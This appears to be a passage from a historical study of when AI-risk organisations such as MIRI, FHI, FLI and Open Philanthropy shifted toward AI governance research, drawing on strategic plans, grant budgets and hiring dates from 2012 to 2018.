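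Graduate students kept asking MIRI for research topics, so Muehlhauser planned a series of short project descriptions. He expected to wait for Bostrom's book, due that summer, but at least one description came earlier, since it refers to the book as forthcoming. Grace and Muehlhauser's *Project guide* proposes a study of the concrete ways an AI could gain influence over world affairs. The guide touches on governance only where it lists better prevention, for instance through surveillance or stronger security, as one benefit of the study. Grace and Muehlhauser wanted the researcher to be familiar with a broad range of computer science and robotics, and did not ask for a lawyer or a political scientist.

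Others came closer to a case for governance in those months but then turned back to technical work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and an adviser to CSER, gave most of the premises for such a case in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He expected a race to improve and deploy AI, as there had been with nuclear weapons, and thought regulation might struggle to keep up. He noted that the field had no single international body to set guidelines. He thought advanced AI would probably be easier to police than engineered microbes, because it would require a lot of infrastructure and expertise, and that existing restrictions on nuclear technology could be a model for controlling certain systems. But he saw the lack of a technical framework for research on AI risk as the key obstacle, and to address it he proposed a retreat of a week or two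 for about a dozen researchers, rather than a treaty or an agency.

Daniel Dewey of FHI made a similar choice in May 2014 and showed his reasoning in his slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014). He starts from the danger that someone will accidentally misuse a very powerful AI, which then improves itself and causes damage worldwide. He lists three kinds of complete solution. The first is for engineers to make accidents acceptably rare, and the second is for governments to centralise or restrict some kinds of AI research and use. The third is radical: extreme regulation backed by surveillance, or a deliberately controlled intelligence explosion guided by humane values.

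Dewey then set all of them aside. He thought planning and carrying out a complete solution was "probably too hard" because nobody had enough information. He preferred to make the people who would eventually face the problem better informed, better coordinated and better equipped with technical knowledge. He thought scientists could do most of this, with "a dash" of policy on technological risk. Although coordination was one of his three aims, none of the five headings in his list of research questions was about it. They covered intelligence explosions, powerful planning, the goals such systems tend to adopt, global side effects and control.

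So regulation was a known option at FHI in the spring of 2014, and Dewey, one of its researchers, had considered it and ranked it second. The contents of Dewey's slides count as early governance work, but the slides recommend a different option first.

### MIRI's plan of June 2014

The best single document for testing whether the turn had begun is MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), from June, because it says what one of the main groups would do and what it expected the others to do. For the rest of the year MIRI would continue to:

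- reduce its public outreach, leaving most of it to FHI, CSER, FLI, Russell and others;
- finish a few pending strategic projects and then cut back on strategy, leaving most of that to FHI, to CSER and FLI "if they hire researchers", and to some others;
- put more into technical research on Friendly AI.

MIRI's reasons were largely the same as in April 2013, but Muehlhauser was now more confident in them. Research had progressed in many areas, and he saw no sign that MIRI was running out of tractable problems. The university groups had done well at outreach, helped by their affiliations and impressive advisory boards. As a result, AI researchers were beginning to accept that the subject was important and to ask what the technical research agenda was, so MIRI wanted to have one ready.

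The plan has three goals for the next six to twelve months: more Friendly AI research, more researchers and the money to pay for both. Newcomers had found it hard to contribute at MIRI's workshops, so the next workshops would be mostly for experienced people. MIRI would also invite individual visitors to work on specific problems and give its own researchers time to make progress alone and together.

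To recruit researchers, MIRI planned to publish an overview of its technical agenda, give tutorials in many cities and turn Yudkowsky's blog essays into a book. It would also keep funding independent workshops and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted students. It might offer cash prizes or advertise in magazines for mathematicians and computer scientists, and it was discussing collaborations with Berkeley. It had already improved its job offer to researchers.

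MIRI's fundraising target for 2014 was $1.7 million. A one-day appeal in May had raised about $110,000, plus about $61,000 in matching funds and prizes. MIRI was looking for a full-time director of development. It expected few grants that year and doubted that companies would sponsor work with so little commercial relevance.

Nothing in the plan concerns policy, governments or competition between developers. Taken alone, the plan is evidence against an early turn, because a leading group was planning to spend less on the kind of research that included governance, and the interest that outreach had raised among AI researchers was in technical problems.

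But Muehlhauser assumed that strategy research would continue elsewhere, chiefly at FHI, and he named the groups he expected to do it. About a year later, FLI was awarding the SAIRC grant, which FHI and CSER shared. So MIRI's plan is also what we would expect if strategy research was moving to other organizations. Whether it was growing or shrinking overall depends on whether FHI was adding more of it than MIRI was dropping, and we can't tell that from MIRI's plan.

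In June 2014 MIRI did not know whether CSER or FLI would hire any researchers, so the work it was giving up had only one definite recipient.

### Bostrom's chapter and FLI's survey

*Superintelligence* came out that summer. Most of the book is about how superintelligence might arise and how to control it, but a late chapter, "The strategic picture", deals with society. Bostrom argues there that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he applies this to hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post for Katja Grace's online reading group, he thinks faster computers probably make things worse because they bring machine intelligence sooner and give a better chance to small projects, which are less likely to care about safety. The chapter then discusses competition and collaboration between AI projects, with a box explaining the race model, and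 ends with the principle that superintelligence should be for the benefit of all humanity.

Miles Brundage, then at a science policy centre at Arizona State University, was the kind of reader who would have noticed a programme for governance if the book had contained one. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, admires the book and calls its treatment of society lucid. But he finds "little in the way of concrete suggestions". Bostrom mentions that AI companies might invest in one another, for example, without explaining how to get competitors to do it. Nor does he say much about which technologies to slow down. Brundage contrasts this with the book's more significant contribution to technical safety. (He submitted the review in September 2014 and revised it the following July, so part of it may reflect what he had come to want from the field by then.)

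FLI's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from early 2015, goes furthest toward proposing governance research. It was a guide for potential applicants for FLI grants. Its last section, "Policy and Collaboration", opens with nuclear technology and biotechnology, where good policy is at least part of the reason there have been no global disasters so far, and suggests looking for equivalent policies for AI. Researchers could compare global, national and organisational rules, or mandatory and voluntary ones, and ask whether to monitor software, hardware, projects or individuals. They could judge each policy by whether anyone could verify and enforce it, how far it would reduce risk, and whether the people needed to carry it out would want to.

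In an earlier section on forecasting, FLI asks when governments are likely to ban, monitor, shut down or nationalise AI projects, and what makes international collaboration possible, with the Concorde aircraft and the International Space Station as examples. On races, FLI considers both that competing projects may be more accident-prone, as "Racing to the Precipice" implies, and that they may be safer because a balance of power makes them cooperate and watch one another.

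This is far more developed than the four questions of 2012, but it is a small part of the guide. The section on policy and collaboration takes up one page of 27, compared with twelve for long-term technical research and four for forecasting. Several earlier pages cover near-term economic policy and law, with much of the discussion about unemployment, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. *Research priorities*, a companion document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, likewise describes a field that ranges from economics, law and philosophy to computer security. A researcher who counts every page on law or economics as governance will get a much larger share for governance than one who counts only pages on policy for catastrophic risk.

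### Three readings of the same documents

The table separates proposals from commitments. A document can be full of analysis and still have "no" in both columns.

| Document | Does it propose work on governance? | Does it commit staff or money to governance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muehlhauser's questions, 2012 | Yes, as questions for readers | No |
| MIRI's strategy, April 2013 | No | No, though it funds some strategy |
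| "Racing to the Precipice", 2013 | By implication | No |
| The conversations of October 2013 and January 2014 | Once, in passing | No |
| Grace and Muehlhauser's guide, 2014 | No | No |
| Dewey's slides, May 2014 | A little | No |
| MIRI's plan, June 2014 | No | No |
| *Superintelligence*, mid-2014 | In general terms | No |
| FLI's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, early 2015 | Yes, to grant applicants | Not itself, but grants followed |

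These documents give little support to the claim that the turn had already begun in 2014. None of them contains a plan, a budget line or a staff post for governance, and the claim would need at least one of these as evidence. MIRI's announcement of April 2013 shows that a group could state a change of direction openly, with reasons and names, but nobody published anything comparable about governance before 2015.

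The claim does not quite fail a hoop test, because the plans are all MIRI's. FHI produced a model, some slides and a book, which show what its researchers were thinking about but not how FHI meant to use its next grant. A private FHI plan from 2014 for a policy centre would support the claim, and Muehlhauser's worry about discussing government intervention makes such a plan a little less unlikely. Still, FLI's invitation to applicants in early 2015 is the earliest document here in which a funder asks for research on AI policy.

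The minor-strand reading fits much better. Arms races, dealings with governments and ways of slowing things down are all in the 2012 list, and all are still in FLI's survey, among many other subjects. But this reading predicts so little that it could hardly have failed. If the number of people working on governance had grown from one to three between 2012 and 2014, the lists would probably look the same.

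The continuity is also less impressive because much of it comes from the same few people. Muehlhauser wrote the 2012 questions and MIRI's plans, and co-wrote the project guide. In 2014 he also compiled a list of strategic studies that others could undertake. Grace's reading group recommended the list, and FLI thanks him for it in its survey. Dewey made the slides, helped to draft the research priorities, and is one of the few writers on AI policy cited in FLI's survey. If FLI copied some of its questions from Muehlhauser, finding them in both places is evidence of his lasting interest, but little evidence of how many others shared it.

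Muehlhauser described a division of labour in October 2013, when he had no obvious reason to invent one, and wrote it into the plan of June 2014. The rest of the record is consistent with his account, since most of the new strategic writing of these years came from FHI. But the split was never clean. Shulman worked on the race model while on MIRI's staff, and people at MIRI spent more than 100 hours in 2013 commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*.

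The strategy work that MIRI handed over to FHI included forecasts of AI progress and models of self-improvement, and governance was a small part of it. FHI could have accepted all of it and gone on writing about intelligence explosions. The division of labour therefore explains why a governance programme would later grow more easily at FHI than at MIRI, but not why anyone at FHI decided to start one.

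## What do grants and budgets show?

MIRI's June 2014 plan left most strategy work to FHI and some newer groups, and budgets can show whether anyone then spent more on it. In February 2017 Sebastian Farquhar, writing for the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated spending across the whole field. His figures, published in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), cover organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. Where possible, he counted money in the year people did the work rather than the year a donor announced the grant.

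### A rising level and a falling share

| Year | AI strategy | Technical AI safety | All AI safety | Strategy as a share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $0.80m | $0.95m | $1.75m | 46% |
| 2015 | $0.93m | $2.35m | $3.28m | 28% |
| 2016 | $1.50m | $4.66m | $6.56m | 23% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $2.14m | $5.66m | $9.09m | 24% |

The rest of the money in 2016 and 2017 went to ethics, outreach and rationality training.

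Strategy spending grew by a factor of 2.7 between 2014 and the forecast for 2017, while total spending grew by a factor of 5.2, so strategy's share roughly halved. Farquhar wrote at the time that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field. He thought this was probably because it was harder to say how someone should train for non-technical work. His explanation implies a shortage of people, which counts a little against the idea that researchers lacked only money.

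The strategy share fell because other spending grew, not because anyone abandoned strategy. Most of the drop came in 2015, when MIRI's budget rose from $0.95m to $1.65m and the figures first included safety researchers at AI companies, who added another $0.70m. Farquhar very roughly estimated the cost of each company researcher at $300,000, and warned that several had moved from the non-profits, so the same people now cost far more. Without the companies, the strategy share runs 46%, 36%, 30% and 31%, a fall of a third instead of a half.

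The article also contains some mistakes, or at least inconsistencies. The text says strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table shows them growing from $0.93m to $1.50m, or 61%. The figure for 2015 is 16%, so he may have meant that year. The forecast total is $9.09m in the table but $10.5m in a heading, partly because the heading includes a guess of $1m for rationality training. Using the larger total would lower the 2017 share to 20%. The 2017 labels for ethics and outreach also appear to be swapped, since the individual budget lines add up to $1.10m for ethics and $0.16m for outreach, the reverse of what the table shows. These problems don't change the broad pattern, but they make differences of a few percentage points unreliable.

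### One line from a conversation

Farquhar's whole strategy figure for 2014 comes from one line in his data, $0.80m for FHI's work on "macrostrategy", the study of how humanity's long-term future depends on present choices. He lists its source as "Conversation". The same line is $0.80m in 2015, $0.70m in 2016 and $1.30m in the forecast for 2017, so it also accounts for nearly all the growth he expected in the strategy figure that year.

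Everything else he coded as strategy totals zero in 2014, $0.13m in 2015, $0.80m in 2016 and $0.84m in 2017. Strategy therefore seems to begin suddenly in 2015 if FHI's line is excluded, but with that line included it is an established activity that grew slowly.

Neither series measures governance. Farquhar wanted to know about strategy, and FHI's strategists spent much of their time on other things, such as how an AI might improve itself. Suppose that some fixed part of FHI's line was governance, and that every other strategy line was governance too. Governance's share of all spending then depends heavily on the part one picks:

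| Part of FHI's line counted as governance | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| Half | 23% | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| A tenth | 5% | 6% | 13% | 11% |
| None | 0% | 4% | 12% | 9% |

Governance gained share between 2014 and 2016 if it made up less than about 35% of FHI's line, and lost share otherwise. FHI's writing from 2014 suggests a figure well below 35%, since even Dewey, who had considered regulation, gave it no heading among his research questions. So governance probably gained share while strategy lost it. This conclusion is weak because it rests on a guess about how FHI's researchers spent their time, but it is at least as reasonable as the opposite conclusion, which readers would draw from Farquhar's table.

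### What went into each category

Farquhar coded MIRI's entire $0.95m in 2014 as technical. But MIRI's review of that year lists 15 strategic analyses, 5 papers or chapters on strategy and 54 expert interviews, against 14 technical papers and reports. Strategy made up 84% of these items, but an interview takes far less work than a paper, and MIRI had begun nearly all the interviews in 2013 or early 2014. It gave them lower priority from mid-2014 because they seemed to be yielding less. It put most of its research effort into finding and training technical researchers.

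So Farquhar's coding of MIRI is defensible, though not exact. If a fifth of MIRI's budget had gone to strategy, strategy's share in 2014 would have been 57%, and its later fall would have been even steeper. Little of that fifth would have gone to governance, because several of the 15 analyses replied to critics of MIRI's views on AI, and others dealt with trends in information technology or how to make forecasts.

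MIRI also wrote that it was happy to support strategic research if donors earmarked money for it and the work took little management. It was contributing to AI Impacts on that basis until the earmarked funds ran out. For this one organisation, then, the amount of strategy work depended quite directly on donors asking for it.

Some of the projects Farquhar coded as strategy have little to do with governance. The abstracts in Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describe what the grantees meant to do:

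- A Harvard project on "mechanism design" would work out rules under which many AI systems, each pursuing its own reward, behave well together. Its two test problems come from machine learning.
- AI Impacts would compare the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies.
- A Stanford economist would look for the best path of taxes and subsidies as machines take over the economy. This is policy, but about living standards and not about catastrophe.

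Farquhar excluded near-term AI policy, and two of FLI's grants that bear most directly on law and regulation are missing from his data. One funded Peter Asaro to study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm and to recommend policies. The other funded Heather Roff to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control. A count of all AI governance would include both grants and drop the Harvard project. Farquhar said that many people from outside the AI safety community were moving into near-term policy, so his figures could miss a lot of growth.

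If only SAIRC and a small Yale group on the global politics of AI count as governance, the 2016 total outside FHI's own line falls from $0.80m to $0.52m, nearly all of it from one grant. The break-even point for FHI's line then drops from 35% to about 23%.

### The grant for a policy centre

SAIRC's money came from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) first grant competition, which followed Elon Musk's gift of $10m in January 2015. According to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015), it called for proposals on 22 January, with initial proposals due on 1 March and full ones on 17 May. FLI announced its choices on 1 July and paid out the grants on 1 September. The multi-year grants were to end in August 2018.

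Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) sets out two kinds of grant. Small teams could apply for $100,000 to $500,000 for a project on almost anything that would make AI more robust or beneficial. Centre grants, of $500,000 to $1.5m, were for one subject only, AI policy, including forecasting. A centre was to ask which policies were worth studying, how to judge them, and which came out best. FLI expected the last of these to take up most of the work, including detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under different policies. (Both web pages carry the date 6 December 2015, so anyone who dated the call by its page would put it five months after the award.)

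In January the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also said that it expected to give very roughly 50% of the money to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education, adjusted for the quality of the applications. In July it chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and recommended $1.5m for Bostrom's centre, the most the call allowed. That was about 21% of the roughly $7m in awards, close to the 20% expected for policy. The conference and education grants came to about $449,000, or 6%, compared with the 15% expected for education.

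The year in which SAIRC first appears in a budget series depends on how its grant is dated. Counted by date of award, the centre adds $1.5m to 2015. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because universities take months to process a grant. On that assumption, SAIRC adds nothing to 2015 and about $0.56m to 2016. But his own line for SAIRC departs from it, with $0.13m in 2015 and $0.50m in each of the next two years, as if spending had begun in October 2015. Without this exception, strategy spending outside FHI's own line would start in 2016 instead of 2015.

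The centre did not spend everything on policy, either. The proposal, reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, promises a "step change in technology policy" and policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, but the University of Oxford announced the grant as funding for both policy and technical research. By September 2016 the centre listed three publications: one by Bostrom on the strategic effects of openness in AI development, one by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and a technical paper by Armstrong and others on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Its projects at the time included one with MIRI on decision theory, in support of the technical agenda, as well as work on arms races and the politics of AI. Farquhar coded all of SAIRC as strategy, so his figure somewhat overstates the centre's governance spending.

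### Did the money come before the idea?

Musk gave his money for research to keep AI beneficial, and his public statement doesn't mention policy. Within days, FLI was offering centre grants solely for AI policy. So FLI's organisers may have had the idea before Musk's gift let them act on it.

The order is harder to establish at FHI and CSER. They had 38 days between the call and the deadline for first proposals, which needed only 500 to 1,000 words on a centre. Two institutes with close ties could have written that in an afternoon, whether or not they had wanted such a centre for years.

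FLI, the donor, and FHI, the applicant, were also already connected. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) mentions that Dewey, then a research fellow at FHI, was highly involved in administering the call. Expert reviewers and a panel judged the proposals, so his involvement is no sign of favouritism. But FHI's views could easily have reached FLI before the call came out. If so, the invitation to study policy was partly FHI's own idea, which FLI then offered to fund. The contrast between a donor-led turn and one led by researchers' arguments is therefore less sharp than it looks.

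Open Philanthropy's own contribution seems to have had little to do with governance. After the call for proposals came out, Open Philanthropy worked closely with FLI and concluded that Musk's money, capped at $6m for this round, would leave good proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk credits both Open Philanthropy and Musk with funding the new centre, which is fair, since the two sums paid for one programme. But Open Philanthropy meant its money for additional projects, not for the centre, and at the review meeting in June its representatives concentrated on the proposals that its decision would affect. FLI would quite possibly have funded the centre without Open Philanthropy's money.

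Open Philanthropy was not pressing for policy research at that time either. The directions it found especially promising were transparency, robustness, calibrated uncertainty, forecasting and teaching AI systems human values. It also saw some risk that work in this field would lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grant to reduce that risk on balance.

It is clearer that the work came before the dedicated funding in the next wave of governance grants. Kumar reports that by September 2016 Carrick Flynn was helping Dafoe set up a research group on the global politics of AI as one of SAIRC's projects, and that Dafoe and Bostrom were writing a paper together. The first money specifically for that work came ten months later. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records $299,320 in July 2017 for two research assistants and other costs,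 and Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* records a further $276,000. These donors were enlarging an existing project, but SAIRC had supported it from the start, so FLI's money in 2015 had helped to create it.

### FHI's income before and after 2015

If only a lack of money had been holding governance back, FHI should have taken it up as soon as it could afford to. Sandberg gives enough of FHI's accounts to look for that point. The Oxford Martin School, an Oxford body for interdisciplinary research, provided £1.3m between 2006 and 2012 and £1.2m between 2012 and 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9m between 2013 and 2016 for research on risk models, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. Together these come to a little over £4m in about eleven years. Sandberg estimates that the Martin School supplied 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 and the other two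 sources 20% each, apparently leaving out the FLI grants.

The £1.2m grant was for analysing long-range technological change and the potential social impacts of "future transformative technologies". This could cover AI governance, but the programme's best-known result was an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. FHI had money it could have used for a policy centre in 2012 and did not start one, which is modest evidence against the claim that money was enough. The evidence would be stronger if the grant had been unrestricted, or if FHI had not also been writing *Superintelligence* at the time.

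FHI's funding was much larger after 2015. Its researchers received $1.8m in FLI's first round, most of it presumably through SAIRC, and the European Research Council awarded €2m for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The 2018 grant alone was about three times the total Sandberg lists for the years before. This growth is consistent with his account that FHI could at last choose its own subjects, but also with the possibility that its new subject had attracted donors.

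### The Leverhulme grant

The biggest academic grant of 2015 came from the Leverhulme Trust. In December it gave £10m for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners, according to Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). At first sight this is independent evidence of a turn toward governance, since the Trust is a general funder of research and has no history with MIRI or FHI.

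The Leverhulme grant is only partly independent evidence, however. According to the Future of Life Institute's news release, CSER developed the proposal and built on the agenda from the Puerto Rico conference. Bostrom was to lead the Oxford part and Russell the Berkeley part, and the new centre would work closely with SAIRC. So although the idea came from inside this circle, the Leverhulme Trust's decision is evidence that somebody outside it found the subject worth £10m.

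Farquhar counted little of the grant, only $0.05m for the centre in 2016 and $0.50m in 2017, because a new centre takes time to hire. He coded this spending as ethics, although he described the centre's work as value alignment and policy implications. Coding it as strategy instead would raise strategy's share in 2017 from 24% to 29%, and the forecast would then show a clear recovery from 2016.

### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2016 to 2018

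Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder in these years, so how it divided its money matters more than any other donor's choices. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser, who had moved to Open Philanthropy from MIRI, listed every grant the organisation had made at least partly for AI governance. He estimated whether under 35%, 35% to 90%, or over 90% of each grant supported governance, but he called the figures "just guesses" and had chosen the cutoffs for convenience.

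The table below shows his guesses beside the amounts of some of the main grants. A dash means the grant is not on his list, so governance was presumably not part of the reason for it.

| Grant | Amount | Part for governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley, 2016 | $5.56m | – |
| MIRI, 2016 | $0.50m | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | $0.03m | 35–90% |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30m over three years | 35–90% |
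| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75m over three years | – |
| FHI, 2017 | $2.00m | under 35% |
| UCLA School of Law, 2017 | $1.54m | over 90% |
| Dafoe at Yale, 2017 | $0.30m | over 90% |
| FHI, 2018 | £13.3m | under 35% |
| Dafoe at FHI, 2018 | $0.43m | over 90% |

In 2016 the money went overwhelmingly to technical work. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the grants to Russell's centre at Berkeley and to MIRI under August, and together they came to more than $6m. AI Impacts received only $32,000, which Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) describes as money for strategic questions. Apart from a renewal for FLI, Muehlhauser's list has two other grants from 2016, one to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and one to George Mason University for the economist Robin Hanson. Only Hanson's was more than 90% for governance.

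The change in 2017 is easier to see. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a gift in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings on the governance of advanced AI. Together with the money for Dafoe at Yale, this comes to $1.84m, nearly all for governance work. That is not far below the $2.14m that Farquhar had forecast the whole field would spend on strategy that year, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because recipients could spread a gift over several years. Another governance grant supported Richard Danzig's work at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Muehlhauser's list has no dedicated governance grants in 2015, one in 2016, and three each in 2017 and 2018. If the turn is measured by such grants from the main funder, it began in 2017 or a little before.

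The share, however, depends almost wholly on the OpenAI grant. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* says that most of OpenAI's work was technical research to advance the state of the art. But the grant also put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. Muehlhauser's guess of 35% to 90% makes sense as a description of why Open Philanthropy made the grant, but it would be much too high as a description of what OpenAI's staff did with the $30m.

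The five grants from 2017 in the table add up to $37.6m. Under Muehlhauser's bands, governance received between 32% and 79% of that. If we count OpenAI as technical, governance received between 4% and 7%. If we leave OpenAI out, governance received between 22% and 33% of the remaining money. We can't use these figures to call 2017 a turn toward governance or away from it without first deciding what the OpenAI grant was for.

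*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a later statistical analysis, used 107 grants that the funder's website listed under risks from advanced AI, but found only three under that heading in the downloadable database. It also fitted a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by about $9m a year but accounted for only 42% of the variation. Muehlhauser explains that governance spending was uneven because it depended on available staff time and which opportunities turned up. A large total in one year may therefore reflect one good opportunity more than a change of policy.

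General support for FHI causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the amount as $1,995,425, and Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of it supported governance. He guessed the same for the £13.3m grant in 2018. Up to £4.7m of that grant could therefore have been for governance, about 14 times the £323,646 that Open Philanthropy gave specifically for Dafoe's research at Oxford. Counting only the grants with "governance" or "politics" in their titles would miss what may have been the largest sum. But it would also be wrong to count the full £4.7m in 2018, because Sandberg recalls that limits on hiring at Oxford left a large part of the grant unspent.

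## What do hiring and founding dates show?

Staff records are a useful check on budgets, because budgeted money may go unspent. But sources give dates that differ by a year or more for when SAIRC and GovAI began at Oxford and when Allan Dafoe arrived to run GovAI, mostly because they are dating different events.

### When SAIRC and GovAI began

Creighton, writing for the funder, FLI, has SAIRC founded in 2015. Sandberg, who worked at FHI, has it starting in 2016.

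Both 2015 and 2016 are defensible founding dates for SAIRC. FLI awarded the grant on 1 July 2015. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), a 3 December announcement about a different centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk already described SAIRC as a collaboration led by Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Five days later, Conn (2015) publicised vacancies at FHI in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* *Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*, a forum post with the full advertisement, lists three research posts at SAIRC, with applications due by noon on 6 January 2016. SAIRC therefore had money and directors in 2015 and got its first new researchers in 2016. A funder would naturally count from the award, while a colleague may be more likely to remember when the researchers arrived.

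Sources also disagree about when GovAI began. Sandberg dates its launch to 2017. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for Britain's national research assessment, gives 2018 as the year it was established. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the programme in its report on the last quarter of 2017, which it published in the new year. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists the launch under both October to December 2017 and February 2018, so anyone using it to count new programmes would count GovAI twice.

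Oxford's case study calls GovAI a centre, but Creighton still called it a program in August 2018. By January 2019, GovAI was using the name Center for the Governance of AI. The 2018 date may therefore refer to the renaming or to the year Oxford formally employed GovAI's director.

| Date | Event | Kind of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI awards the SAIRC grant | Award |
| 8 December 2015 | FLI publicises FHI's vacancies, three of them at SAIRC | Advertisement |
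| 25 July 2016 | Miles Brundage starts as SAIRC's policy researcher | First governance hire |
| By September 2016 | Dafoe and Carrick Flynn are setting up a group on the global politics of AI | Informal start |
| By the third quarter of 2017 | Dafoe is working at FHI on leave from Yale | Arrival |
| October–December 2017 | FHI forms GovAI | Opening |
| 4 September 2018 | Oxford's employment of Dafoe begins | Formal contract |
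| By January 2019 | GovAI calls itself a center | Renaming |

The table runs for more than three years, and a historian could pick almost any row as the start of governance work at Oxford.

### When Dafoe joined

Sandberg writes that Dafoe joined FHI in 2017, but Oxford's case study dates his employment from September 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute's (2017) update for the third quarter of that year explains the difference. Dafoe was still an assistant professor at Yale, on a year's sabbatical to work with FHI as a research associate. In those three months he organised the strategy team with Flynn, worked with Brundage on evidence for a House of Lords committee, and wrote a research agenda. So he was helping to run FHI's governance work for about a year before Oxford employed him.

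Other dates in the case study are misleading in the same way. It lists Armstrong as employed from August 2015, although FHI hired him in 2011, and Bostrom from October 2012, seven years after he founded the institute. Ben Garfinkel's date is October 2018, but he was already studying international governance at FHI a year earlier. Seven of the eight researchers in the case study had apparently worked with FHI before their listed dates, and only Brundage's date matches FHI's announcements. The dates probably mark the start of particular contracts.

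If these were arrival dates, they would show no order in FHI's hiring. Armstrong, a technical researcher, would come first in 2015, followed by Brundage for policy in 2016, the technical researcher Owain Evans in 2017, and Dafoe and Garfinkel in 2018.

### FHI's AI posts in order

FHI's own reports, Sandberg's history and Rice's timeline together give a better list. The table leaves out interns and anyone who worked mainly on subjects other than AI safety or AI governance.

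| Year | Technical posts | Governance posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Stuart Armstrong | – |
| 2012 | Daniel Dewey | – |
| 2013 | – | – |
| 2014 | – | – |
| 2015 | Owain Evans | – |
| 2016 | Jan Leike | Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn (as project manager) |
| 2017 | – | Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung (a doctoral student) |
| 2018 | – | Jeffrey Ding (at work by March) |

FHI filled three technical posts before its first governance post. From 2016 it filled six governance posts and one technical post. On this evidence, the governance turn at FHI came in 2016 or 2017. But the table includes only ten people, and some are hard to classify. Armstrong, for example, was lead author of the model of AI races. The table also omits Carl Frey, who studied automation and jobs, and Nick Beckstead, who co-wrote a policy brief on technological risks in 2014. Both joined in 2013, so counting either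 as a governance researcher would move the first governance post back three years.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016), which Rice dates to 25 January 2017, reports that FHI had increased its work on AI strategy and meant to make it "an even stronger focus in 2017". FHI was therefore recruiting a leading specialist in international relations from a top American university. The review is the closest thing in the governance record to MIRI's announcement of April 2013, because it gives a direction and describes the person who would lead the work. Unlike MIRI, FHI didn't propose to do less of anything. The review also reports weekly meetings with DeepMind on technical safety.

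The review makes it harder to credit the turn to Dafoe's arrival. FHI hired Brundage a year before Dafoe came, and it had decided to expand before Dafoe started. But Dafoe was already writing a paper with Bostrom in 2016, and the description of the specialist fits him so well that FHI probably had him in mind. His work could have persuaded FHI to expand.

FHI's other appointments suggest that the cause may not have been specific to AI. In August 2016, a month after Brundage started, Piers Millett joined FHI as its first international policy specialist on biotechnology. He had been acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. New money or a growing interest in policy across the institute could explain why FHI hired him, but a lesson about AI companies or the cost of computation would not.

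The technical column is short partly because researchers left. Leike, a machine-learning researcher, moved to DeepMind within months of joining FHI, though he remained an FHI associate. If AI companies could offer technical researchers better jobs, FHI's staff would have shifted toward governance even if its priorities had not changed.

### Work that payrolls miss

Hiring records don't show when existing staff change subject. By April 2016 Bostrom and Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher, had written or drafted SAIRC's first two strategy papers. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence on AI to a parliamentary committee that spring, also before Brundage started. In 2017 Carl Shulman, who had worked on strategy at MIRI, was helping Bostrom with AI policy.

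Counting everyone under a heading errs the other way, by overstating how many people worked on governance. In its report on the first quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) lists seven people under "Macrostrategy and AI Strategy" and three under "AI Safety". But Ord was preparing a book on existential risk and finishing a paper on why we see no aliens, and Anders Sandberg worked on subjects including human extinction and biosecurity. Of the seven, only Brundage and perhaps Bostrom seem to have spent most of that quarter on AI governance.

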